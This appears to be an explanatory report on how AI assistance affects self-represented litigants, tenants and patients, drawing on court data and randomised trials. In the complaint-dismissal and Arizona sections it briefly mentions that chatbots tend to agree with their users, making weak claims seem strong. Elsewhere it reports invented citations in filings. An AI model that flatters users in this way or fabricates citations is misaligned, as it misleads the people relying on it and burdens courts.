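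The same problem distorts measured outcomes. If half of all cases are quick, and judges dismiss 80% of the quick cases and 20% of the slow ones, the dismissal rate is 50% once every case has ended. Among the spring 2025 cases that have ended so far, it would be 80%, because only the quick ones would have ended.

Shah and Levy dealt with this by following every case for the same 180 days after filing, as survey analysts can also do. They kept only cases filed by 4 July 2025, 180 days before the data stopped, and ignored any ending after 180 days, even in older cases. In the example, the analysis would then include only the quick half of endings for both 2020 and 2025, and the false change would disappear.

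With this correction, self-represented cases ended about as quickly after ChatGPT's release as from 2015 to 2019. But the 180-day window leaves out slow cases. The paper's counts imply that only about a third of self-represented cases end within that time, and hardly any of those would have gone to trial. A longer window captures more cases but excludes the most recent ones, which are the most likely to involve AI.

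### Rates and counts

Among cases that ended within 180 days, the share of each outcome changed little, but the number of each grew a lot. In this table, the later shares are averages since ChatGPT's release, and the later counts are for cases filed in spring 2025. The counts of wins and losses are calculated from the shares.

| Outcome for self-represented party | Share before | Share after | Cases per quarter before | Cases in spring 2025 |
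|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% | About 1,200 | Over 2,500 |
| Settled | 20% | 23% | About 390 | Over 900 |
| Lost | 19% | 13% | About 380 | About 520 |
| Won | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 20 | Under 40 |
| All cases that ended | | | About 2,000 | Over 4,000 |

The shares suggest that AI has done little for self-represented people, even though more than twice as many of them settled. Both findings are correct, because the shares describe a typical case and the counts describe how many people got something from the courts.

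Georgetown Law sees the fall in losses and the rise in settlements as signs that outcomes may be improving. The increase in dismissals offsets half of the fall in losses. Some of the rest may come from a change in who is in the data. The figures appear to include self-represented defendants, who often lose by failing to respond, and their share of self-represented cases fell from about 19% to 9%. If these defendants lost half of their cases and everyone else lost 12%, that shift alone would lower the overall loss rate from 19% to about 15%.

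The court data also do not show how much money people received or whether their problem was resolved. A settlement usually ends the dispute, but a dismissal closes the case without solving the person's problem. Someone who lost a job through discrimination and had their case dismissed over a missed deadline is no better off, and has lost $405 if they paid the court filing fee.

### What the extra plaintiffs would have done otherwise

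The value of the extra settlements depends on what would have happened otherwise. About 2,000 more cases ended per quarter in spring 2025 than before ChatGPT, including about 510 more settlements. If the earlier cases would have gone on as before, these increases come from the extra litigants.

If none of them would have sued without AI, their suits produced 510 settlements that would not otherwise exist. Some of these people might still have got something by writing a letter or complaining to a regulator, so the true gain is probably smaller. The other 1,490 or so gained nothing from the court. Most of them lost time, and many lost the filing fee. Nan Zhong, a software manager who sued four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son, may be someone who would not have sued without AI. He told Law360 Pulse that he had approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations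 without finding one to take the cases. He and his son drafted the suits with AI, and one of them partly survived a motion to dismiss.

If all of them would otherwise have hired lawyers, the same 510 settlements could represent a loss. For example, if lawyers would have settled half of the 2,000 cases, going without one led to 490 fewer settlements (1,000 - 510). These people would have saved on legal fees, but a lawyer might also have won them larger sums. The number of settlements would be the same only if lawyers would have settled 25.5% of the cases (510 / 2,000).

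The truth is probably a mixture. If a share *s* of the extra litigants would have hired a lawyer who settled half of their cases, and the rest would not have sued, then:

Settlements gained per quarter = 510 − 2,000 × *s* × 0.5

With *s* at 20%, the gain is 310 settlements. It reaches zero when *s* is 51%.

The number of cases filed by lawyers gives a rough idea of *s*. Cohen-Sasson found that the average number of self-represented plaintiffs per quarter rose by 2,271 after ChatGPT's release, while cases with lawyers fell by 1,017. If every lost case had become a self-represented one, 45% of the increase would be people who had dropped their lawyers. The true share is probably lower, because in one of the two categories with the largest rises, the decline in cases with lawyers began before ChatGPT, and in the other, both kinds of case increased. The change also depends on the starting date.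 Zhang and colleagues found 21% more cases with lawyers in fiscal 2025 than in 2022, but 3% fewer than in 2019. They also found that household spending on legal services was 12% above its earlier trend in 2025, so people have not stopped paying lawyers in general. But in all of these totals, new clients could be offsetting the loss of old ones.

Both scenarios assume that the extra litigants sued without a lawyer because of AI. If the cause was instead hardship or weaker enforcement, they would have sued without a lawyer anyway, and the only benefit from AI would be any improvement in their results. Randomised trials in courts, covered in the next section, can measure such improvements directly.

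### Dismissals of AI-flagged complaints

Cohen-Sasson compared the outcomes of complaints, starting from 12,842 that self-represented plaintiffs had filed in civil rights cases and a group of other cases under federal statutes. The study scored each complaint for signs of AI based on how little its sentences varied in length, how often it used words that chatbots favour, and how varied its vocabulary was, without using a commercial detector. The main comparison covers only complaints that plaintiffs wrote in their own format, because the standard wording of court forms hides signs of AI.

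Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with AI-flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered (47.8% against 39.0%). Yet the flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.4. Plaintiffs won about three of the 47 flagged cases that reached a clear judgment (6.4%) and 28 of the 333 others (8.4%), a difference that could easily be chance.

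Cohen-Sasson suggests several explanations. Chatbots may add citations without adding the specific facts that judges look for. Drafting a complaint no longer takes enough effort to deter people with weak claims. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which could make a poor claim seem strong.

Right-censoring could produce much of the same gap. Cohen-Sasson analysed all cases that had ended, without a fixed window, and acknowledges that many recent cases are still open. AI-flagged complaints are on average more recent. Suppose, in the example with quick and slow cases, that half of the flagged cases are too recent for the slow ones to have ended, compared with a fifth of the others. The dismissal rates would be 60% for flagged cases and 53% for the others, very close to the real figures, even if AI made no difference. Comparing complaints filed in the same month, and giving each 180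 days to end, would show how much of the gap remains.

Errors in the flag would normally have the opposite effect, because mixing the two groups makes a real difference look smaller. The figures imply that about a fifth of flagged complaints would have had the same features without AI, and some unflagged ones surely involved it.

The result does not conflict with the stable outcomes that Shah and Levy found. Flagged complaints made up about 17.5% of the ended cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison, so a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher in that group would raise the overall rate by only 1.3 points.

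The gap also doesn't show that AI harmed the people who used it. About 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the data before, compared with 70% of the others. People who would never have sued without AI would otherwise have had no case, but AI could have done real damage to those who would have written a better complaint alone or hired a lawyer. A defence lawyer told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently written with AI. The judge threw out the case, but the lawyer thought the plaintiff would have recovered something if she had had a lawyer.

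### Court workload as a cost to others

Additional cases can harm people who aren't involved in them, for example by lengthening the wait for a judge. Comparing AI users with non-users in the same court would miss this spillover, which is like the slower adjudicators in the deposit example.

Shah and Levy measured workload by counting docket entries, which are the filings, orders and scheduling notices that a court records in each case. They counted entries from the first 180 days of each case in the 54 courts with complete data. By spring 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more entries per court than before ChatGPT. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that the number of cases rose by about 87%. The total increase is roughly 25 extra entries per working day for an average court.

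In its reply, Georgetown Law objects to the word "burden", which Shah and Levy use throughout, because the word blames people for using the only help they can afford. Georgetown Law also points out that represented parties are filing more. The data partly support this, since entries per case rose by 23% in cases where everyone had a lawyer. Entries are also an imperfect measure of effort, because a one-line notice counts the same as a 100-page motion, and some entries come from the other side or the judge. But the extra work can delay other people's cases even if nobody is at fault, because Congress sets the number of federal judges and courts can't add more when the work grows.

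Shah and Levy found that, so far, cases with lawyers have also ended about as quickly as before, measured over windows of 90, 180 and 365 days. This is the most direct evidence on spillovers to other cases, but judges could be keeping up by giving each case less attention. AI may also reduce the work per case. According to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), one judge and many of her colleagues find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on.

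Invented citations also create work for courts. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings that contained them, some filed by lawyers, with the number growing each year. They also tested how well five AI models could check citations, using legal briefs in which they had planted errors. GPT-5, the best of the five, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Newer models may do better, but a clerk would still have to look up each warning.

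Defendants also pay for these lawsuits. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, reports lawyers' accounts of suits against mortgage companies with fake citations and arguments that courts had already rejected. Defence lawyers have an interest in calling such suits baseless. Nobody has measured the total cost. A study would have to separate baseless suits from sound ones before counting legal bills as harm, because a sound suit may make the defendant pay what it owes.

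Researchers could look for delays by comparing Vermont's small federal court, which had a sudden surge in self-represented cases, with some similar courts that had little growth. If cases with lawyers slowed down in Vermont after 2023 but not in those courts, the surge would be the likely cause.

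## Randomised trials of help for tenants and benefit claimants

A legal aid office that randomises its offers of help can estimate how the same people would have fared without it, which court statistics cannot show. Most offices have far more eligible clients than their lawyers can take on, so they have to turn people away. If they choose by lottery, the people they turn away form a fair comparison group, and official files later show how both groups' cases ended.

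Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, describe a lottery of this kind at the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, an office in which law students represent people in Boston. It concerned disputes over unemployment benefits and worked like this:

1. A claimant phoned the office. A student asked about their income and their case, explained the study and asked for consent. Only two or three of more than 200 eligible callers refused.
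2. The researchers drew at random whether the office would offer to represent the caller. They had to do this within 24 hours, because hearings come quickly.
3. Callers who got no offer received the phone numbers of other free services.
4. A few months later, the state benefits agency told the researchers who had won, when, and whether they had a representative.

A caller's chance of getting an offer varied, usually between 25% and 75%, because students wanted more cases in September than in December. If September callers had stronger cases, the group with offers would have won more often for that reason alone. The researchers corrected for this by weighting callers. Someone who got an offer at a 25% chance counted as four people, and someone who got one at a 75% chance counted as 1.33.

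### Unemployment appeals

In Massachusetts, a worker who loses a job through no fault of their own can claim unemployment benefits. If the agency refuses the claim, or the employer objects to an award, the losing side can ask for a new hearing before an administrative law judge. The students gathered documents, researched the law, prepared the claimant to testify and questioned witnesses.

The trial covered 207 cases, of which 78 got an offer and 129 did not:

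| Outcome | With offer | Without offer | Effect of the offer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant won | 76.4% | 71.7% | 4.7 points more (6 fewer to 16 more) |
| Days from first interview to decision | 53.1 | 37.3 | About 40% longer (20% to 70%) |

The gain in wins could easily be due to chance, but the delay almost certainly was not. Representatives need time to investigate and often ask to postpone the hearing. The agency had wrongly refused benefits to roughly a third of the office's clients. They would eventually win and get their back pay, but the delay probably meant more weeks without income. Delay also cost the state money when it had granted benefits that the judge later cancelled. In the 13 such cases, Greiner and Pattanayak estimated a median cost of about $1,500, before the state recovered any of it.

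The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it did show that a gain of 15 points or more was unlikely. Reliably detecting a true gain of 5 points would have taken about 1,200 people in each group, and the office would have needed around 20 years to recruit them at its usual pace.

The effect of having a representative is even less certain. More than 90% of the people with an offer had a representative, but so did about 39% of those without an offer, who found help elsewhere. The offer therefore raised representation by only about 51 percentage points. Dividing the offer's 4.7-point effect by 0.51 gives an effect of about 9 points for having a representative, with a range from −12 to 31. Greiner and Pattanayak's model gave a range from −14 to 23, which they considered too wide to be useful.

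Some readers of the researchers' drafts wanted them to directly compare everyone who had a representative with everyone who did not. The researchers refused because of selection bias, since people who find a lawyer after one office turns them down are probably more persistent and articulate. But in some cases a student may have passed the caller's name to another office, so persistence does not fully explain who found a lawyer.

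Greiner and Pattanayak doubted that poor lawyering explained the result and thought it more likely that the callers were unusually capable or had unusually good cases. Among claimants who appealed against a refusal, 65% of those not offered representation won, compared with 47% across Massachusetts. The state figure includes other offices and other types of dispute, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. A representative also had less to add because the agency had already collected the documents and the judge questioned the witnesses first.

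### Two eviction courts

The same research team ran two trials with tenants in Massachusetts. Both compared an offer of a lawyer for the whole case with more limited legal help, but their results were very different.

*The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) reports on 129 eviction cases in a district court that also hears other kinds of case. About two-thirds of tenants offered a full lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those given limited help. They also received payments or rent waivers worth 9.4 months' rent on average, compared with 1.9 months' for the limited-help group. With so few cases, the 33-percentage-point difference is uncertain by around 16 points either way, but even a 17-point gain would mean one more home kept for about every six offers.

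The other trial, reported in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012), had 184 cases. Most of those that went to court went to a specialist housing court. About 60% of the tenants faced eviction for unpaid rent and 27% for alleged misconduct, and the rest lived in homes that had been through foreclosure. All of them first attended a class or met a lawyer, where they got help with the answer, a tenant's formal reply to the lawsuit. Then 85 were offered full representation by a lawyer. The other 99 could use a "lawyer for the day", who negotiated for them on the day of a hearing but did not argue before the judge. The first group received an average of 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time and the second about 1.7. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in whether tenants kept their homes, in financial outcomes or in anything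 else they measured.

A trial of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more in the share of people who keep their homes. It would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the district court, but it could have missed a gain of 10 points.

The type of court may explain part of the difference. Of the 137 cases in the housing court trial that reached litigation, only seven had a hearing with evidence, and judges made a contested ruling about once in every four cases. Almost all the other cases ended in an agreement that the parties reached by themselves, in the hallway or through mediation. Lawyers therefore had few chances to argue a strong legal defence in front of a judge.

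An older pair of trials gives this explanation some support. In 1972, Stapleton and Teitelbaum reported the results of offering lawyers to young people in two juvenile courts. In one court, the offer cut the share whom judges found delinquent from 56% to 40%. In the other it made no visible difference. They attributed this to the second court's informal proceedings, where judges discouraged lawyers from insisting on their clients' rights.

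The legal aid offices differed too. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy compared how each office found tenants, screened them and argued their cases. An office that seeks out tenants can reach people who would otherwise lose by default, while one that waits for calls gets more people who can cope alone. In the housing court trial, 102 of the 184 tenants made contact before their landlord sued. Because there were only two sites and they differed in several ways, nobody can tell how much each difference mattered.

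Neither trial compared limited help with no help. That comparison is more relevant to AI assistance, because a chatbot that explains the law and drafts a form is more like the class than like the lawyer.

### The Arizona self-help website

A trial in Arizona tested self-help materials from a project led by Daniel Bernal, then a student at Stanford Law School. According to Stanford Law School's *Eviction and the Promise of Self-Help Technologies*, the team watched evicted tenants use early versions, tested three prototypes online with Arizona tenants, worked out the legal logic with housing lawyers and translated everything into Spanish.

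The researchers then randomised which tenants facing eviction received a link to the website. Tenants could use the site to look up their case, check for possible defences, sign up for text reminders, download arguments to make in court and have an answer filled in. In an early report, Bernal (*Eviction by Design*, 2019) and Andy Yuan found no evidence that the materials improved attendance or case outcomes. Tenants who received them were significantly more likely to owe their landlords more money.

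The study's 2025 version again found no overall effect on attendance or outcomes, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025). But Hispanic tenants who received the materials were more likely to face a writ of restitution, the order that allows the tenant's removal. Tenants of corporate landlords who received them were less likely to have the landlord drop the case.

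The coalition, which campaigns for tenants to have free lawyers, claims more in its headline than the evidence supports. The harm appeared in particular groups, and a researcher who checks enough groups will find some differences by chance. On average, one in 20 independent tests of something that has no effect will look statistically significant. Greiner and Pattanayak checked more than a dozen subgroups of their own claimants, so they treated the results only as ideas for future trials. The Arizona result is more plausible than a lone subgroup finding because the early report had already shown higher debts among all the tenants who received the materials.

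The researchers' explanation is that the website changed how tenants responded and that landlords reacted. Without the website, tenants of corporate landlords were 5 percentage points (18.6% in relative terms) more likely than other tenants to have their case dismissed, which implies rates of about 32% and 27%. Out-of-court settlements accounted for the difference, which suggests that these landlords often sue to collect rent and drop the case when the tenant pays. A tenant who learns about possible defences may contest the case instead of paying. If the defence is too weak to win, the landlord may push for removal.

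This account fits the pattern, but court files don't record why a landlord asked for a writ. Tenants could also have lost time reading about defences while their debts grew. Interviews with landlords, or a record of which tenants raised a defence after visiting the site, would help distinguish between these explanations.

The tool was a fixed website that predated ChatGPT. A chatbot could ask about the facts of a tenant's case and warn that a defence is weak. It could also make the same problem worse, because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

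### The Los Angeles trial

Bernal is now running a much larger trial in Los Angeles with Aviv Caspi, also at Stanford, to test simpler ways to get tenants to take part in their cases. In 2023, more than half of tenants in Los Angeles County eviction cases filed no answer, and about a third of cases ended in a default judgment, in which the landlord wins because the tenant did not respond. Nearly 92% of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants, according to Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*.

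Bernal and Caspi (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, registered their plan on 31 March 2026. The intervention was due to run from 1 April to 30 September and the study to the end of 2027. The plan covers 20,000 cases and four changes:

- a redesigned court notice
- a link that lets tenants read the documents in their case
- a link for filing an answer online
- reminders by text message

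There are five versions of the notice, presumably the current one and the new one with neither link, either link or both. Each version is sent with or without text messages, which makes ten groups of 2,000 cases. The last digit of the case number determines the group. The clerk numbers cases in the order landlords file them, so the digit should be unrelated to the tenant or the landlord, and the researchers will check that the groups are similar.

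This method includes tenants who never ask anyone for help. The Harvard trial could not provide evidence about them, because everyone in it had phoned the office.

The five main outcomes are whether the tenant filed an answer, whether the case ended in a default judgment, whether it was dismissed, whether the tenant got a lawyer, and whether the court issued a writ of possession (the eviction order). The researchers will also record attendance at hearings and how long cases last. If they can link the court's files to other records, they plan to add settlement terms, the damages tenants owe, credit scores, and home moves estimated from mobile phone location data.

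About 40% of tenants file an answer under the current notice. The trial can reliably detect a rise as small as 3.1 percentage points from the new notice or either link, and 1.9 points from text messages. No results are out yet. In March 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania registered a related trial, *Tenant information frictions and default judgments in eviction court* (2026), to test whether information makes tenants more likely to appear in court.

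### Stanford's AI tools for tenants

None of the four changes in the Los Angeles trial depends on AI. In August 2026, Stanford announced up to three years of funding to test three more tools with the same court.

The first uses AI to help court staff find legal errors in default judgments before the court enters them. It could help tenants who never respond, since they wouldn't have to do anything. The court could randomise which cases staff check with the tool. However, a landlord whose paperwork has an error may be able to correct it and win a month later, so researchers would have to follow each tenant beyond the first judgment. Even if the tool only delays evictions, it could still help, because a tenant can use an extra month to find another home, whereas delay in the unemployment trial left people without income.

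The second tool asks people about their situation and directs them to suitable legal help. Lawyers' time is limited, so more referrals might only change which tenants get a lawyer. For example, legal aid offices that can take 100 clients a week might accept 50 suitable tenants whom they would not have seen without the tool, and turn away 50 others. The tenants who used the tool would then do better than the comparison group, but the number of tenants with lawyers would not change. The researchers should therefore also count how many tenants have lawyers across the whole court.

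The third is an online platform for settling disputes, which Stanford is designing with the American Arbitration Association and ODR.com. The share of cases that end in agreement would be an easy measure of its success, but an agreement to move out within 30 days would count the same as one that lets the tenant stay and pay off the debt.

### Why filing an answer may not save a home

Help for tenants can increase the number of answers filed in eviction cases more easily than it can prevent evictions, and a court can count those answers within weeks. The extra answers help tenants keep their homes only if they lead to better case outcomes.

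Take an invented group of 1,000 tenants. Without a new notice, 400 file an answer and 160 of them (40%) keep their homes. Of the 600 who file nothing, 120 (20%) keep theirs, perhaps by paying the rent. Now suppose that the new notice persuades 31 more tenants to answer, which is the smallest rise that the Los Angeles trial can reliably detect. The effect on homes depends on what happens to those 31:

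| What the answer does for the 31 tenants | Keep their homes without the notice | Keep their homes with the notice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises their chances to those of other tenants who answer | 6 | 12 | 6 more |
| Makes no difference, because tenants who answer anyway have better defences | 6 | 6 | None |
| Leads some landlords to insist on eviction instead of accepting payment | 6 | 2 | 4 fewer |

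All three cases show the same success on the first outcome. Even the best one adds only 0.6 percentage points to the share of tenants who keep their homes, and a trial would need nearly 90,000 cases in each group to detect that reliably. The Los Angeles trial has about 4,000 in each group for most of its comparisons, so it could show a clear rise in answers without showing whether any homes were saved.

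Evidence from real courts gives some reason for doubt. In one California court, help with drafting answers had no measurable impact on how tenants' cases ended, according to a study summarised by LegalAidResearch, a website on legal aid studies. That study was not randomised. In the Massachusetts housing court trial, most tenants already took part in their cases. Tenants failed to appear at some point in only 19 of the 137 litigated cases, and courts often reversed the resulting rulings, so more participation could hardly have helped them. The extra lawyers' hours also made no detectable difference.

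Appearing in court may also achieve little if the hearing is very short. *Testing Unbundled Legal Services in Housing Court* (Greiner and Griffin, 2020) describes an Albuquerque court where three judges each heard twenty eviction cases in about two hours. Tenants could expect around five minutes each, and almost every case ended in a judgment for the landlord.

Many tenants also need money more than a legal argument. Someone who owes three months' rent and has no defence gains little from a well-drafted answer. Proof Over Precedent's *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* discusses a randomised trial in Memphis of lawyers for tenants, which ran alongside emergency rental aid. Part of the reasoning was that cash alone may fail unless somebody makes sure it reaches the landlord. An AI assistant that helped a tenant apply for such aid might end the case before the tenant had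 to file an answer. That would be a failure on the Los Angeles trial's first outcome but a success on its third, dismissal.

Dismissal is also ambiguous, since a landlord may drop a case because the tenant paid, the paperwork was wrong or the tenant has already left. Eviction orders are closer to what matters, but they miss tenants who move out early to avoid one, and they don't show that some tenants who keep their homes end up with larger debts.

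Researchers therefore need to find out where people live months after the case. Greiner and Griffin planned a pilot in Albuquerque that would randomise 50 tenants to a lawyer, brief advice or written information, then send them up to three surveys about housing security, six weeks apart. The pilot was meant to test whether a full trial could work, so its main outcomes were how many tenants joined and how many answered the surveys. Tenants who have lost their homes are probably the hardest to reach. If 30% of tenants lose their homes and only half of them reply, while 80% of the others do, only 21% of the replies would come from tenants who lost their homes. If evicted tenants who used a chatbot were more likely to reply than evicted tenants who didn't, the chatbot would look worse than it is.

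## Trials of AI help with health problems

In the trials with tenants, researchers could look up how each case ended in court files. Health problems often leave no such record, and most people who see a clinician about a common illness soon recover, even if the treatment was not ideal. An Oxford-led trial instead measured the decisions people made about invented illnesses while using a chatbot. Two studies in Nairobi followed real patients, but the AI helped the clinicians rather than the patients.

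### The Oxford-led trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use at home. Each person read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose the care they needed from five options: looking after themselves, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind their choice.

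Three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right service. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that would fit, and a participant had to name at least one condition from the combined list. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the NHS's.

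Bean and colleagues also put the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another model played the patient:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | About 43% |
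| Simulated patients using one of these models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The 47% comes from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. On average, people in the four groups chose the right service 43% of the time, and the groups did not differ significantly. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

People with a chatbot were worse than the control group at naming a condition and no better at choosing where to go for care. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Yet the GPT-4o users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical questions, so a satisfaction survey alone would have made GPT-4o look helpful.

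### Where the information was lost

On average, models given the full scenario named a relevant condition about 95 times out of 100. In conversations with people, they mentioned one about 69 times out of 100, and people included one in their final answer about 34 times. So about 26 correct answers per 100 were lost before the chatbot mentioned them, and another 35 were lost afterward.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16, the person's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of these people mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. With only 30 transcripts, the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about a third to 70%.

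A doctor would have asked for the missing details. *Towards Better Health Conversations*, a 2025 study of how people talk to models about their health, notes that laypeople may not know which symptoms to mention. It also found that people value a model that asks them questions, even if this delays the answer by several turns. Better questioning could therefore recover some of what is lost when users leave out details.

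The models made mistakes too. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. Another recommended part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency line. Small differences in wording could also change the advice completely. Two participants told GPT-4o about the student's headache, which the scenario's writers meant as a sign of bleeding on the brain. Both said it was terrible and came with a stiff neck and pain from light. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), GPT-4o suggested to one of them that it was a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark, quiet room. The other had added that the headache came on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to seek emergency care.

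The second loss happened when people chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than picking suggestions at random. One person explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

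### Why simulated patients did not predict the result

Simulated users are much cheaper than people, so developers often test chatbots on them. In the trial's simulation, GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use only the symptoms in the scenario, speak simply and have no medical knowledge. The simulated users scored about 14 percentage points above the control group's 47% at naming conditions. Real chatbot users scored at least 12 points below the control group, so a developer who had seen only the simulation would have wrongly concluded that chatbots helped people name conditions.

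The simulation also failed to predict which scenarios would go badly. Where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher on choosing a service and no higher on naming a condition. A one-to-one match would have meant a rise of about 10 points on both. These estimates are rough because each rests on ten scenarios. They rule out a one-to-one match but not a moderate link between the two sets of scores.

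The transcripts suggest some reasons why simulated patients behave differently from real ones. A simulated patient has the whole scenario in its prompt and does not skim it or get bored. Telling GPT-4o to act as if it has no medical knowledge probably doesn't stop it from mentioning the details a doctor would want, or from recognising the right diagnosis in a list. Simulated patients also behave too much alike. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did, while real people varied.

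The models' scores on exam questions were also a poor predictor of how well people did with their help. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical licensing benchmark questions, chosen to match the conditions in the study's scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

Simulated users can still reveal some faults with few resources, such as a chatbot never asking when a headache began. But before using them to estimate how well people will do, a developer would have to test simulated users and real people on the same scenarios and check that the results agree. The legal benchmarks with simulated clients described earlier have not passed such a check, so their scores may be too high.

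### Real illness and newer models

The participants were not ill, received £2.25 each, and faced no consequences for choosing wrongly. Real patients might describe their symptoms better, because someone who has felt a headache come on in seconds doesn't have to notice the word "suddenly" in a text. Pain and fear could also make their descriptions worse, and the trial can't show which effect is larger.

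A bigger limitation is that all three models date from 2024. Today's models are far more capable, so the scores for models alone are out of date, and the scores for people using them may be too. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. The closest studies lack either real users or a comparison with people's usual sources.

Several trials test models on written cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines a feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give health guidance to the public. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), which cites the results, the feature recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way researchers set up such tests accounts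 for some of the failures. In a later test on breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 did best of three models, but all three sometimes underestimated how urgently a patient needed care.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) covers a trial that Google offered to 5,960 US adults through its health app. It compared a basic chatbot with two versions designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. People who used the designed versions felt prepared and confident about what to ask more often than those who used the basic one. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, and it surveyed people right after the conversation, before the appointment. In an earlier study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic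 AI* (2026), a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors watching never had to stop a conversation on safety grounds, although they corrected or added to as many as six. That study had no comparison group.

If the Oxford-led trial were repeated, more people in the control group might use a chatbot as their "usual source" of health information. In a 2026 poll that *CARE-Bench* cites, 32% of US adults said they had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. If many people in the control group did so, the trial would understate the effect of using a chatbot compared with not using one. Researchers could add a group that agrees not to use AI.

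### Checking clinicians' work in Nairobi

In the Nairobi studies, a clinician examined the patient and wrote the notes that the model read, which removes much of the first loss in the Oxford-led trial. Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around the city. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that sends the notes to GPT-4o as the clinician fills them in. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read. A red alert marks a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can overrule.

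*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda gave a random half of the clinicians in each clinic access from the end of January to mid-April 2025. To measure errors, 108 doctors who didn't know the study was about an AI tool rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

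In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%.

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance. Unplanned return visits were about equally common in both groups (6.0% and 6.2%).

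### Fewer errors, similar recoveries

These results are compatible because most errors do not keep people ill. The doctors found a treatment error in about half of the visits, yet about 96% of the patients who answered the phone felt better after eight days. AI Consult prevented about 7.2 treatment errors per 100 visits. If one in 14 of those errors would have left the patient unwell, the tool would prevent 0.5 poor recoveries per 100 visits, which matches the difference measured in the phone calls.

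The fall in errors could also overstate the improvement in care. The doctors judged only the clinicians' notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study. A clinician who asked about allergies but did not record the answer would seem to have made a mistake. Pairs of doctors also agreed only slightly more than chance on whether a visit contained a treatment error, scoring 0.22 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement of this kind has the opposite effect, because it tends to make a real difference look smaller.

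Patients' reports also have flaws. Only about 39% answered the call, and those who were still very ill may have been the hardest to reach. Korom and colleagues also found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if the doctors judged their medicines to be inappropriate (7.9%) than if all their medicines were appropriate (12.3%). Some patients probably expect an antibiotic and go elsewhere if they don't get one. A tool that stopped clinicians from prescribing needless antibiotics could therefore seem to make care worse.

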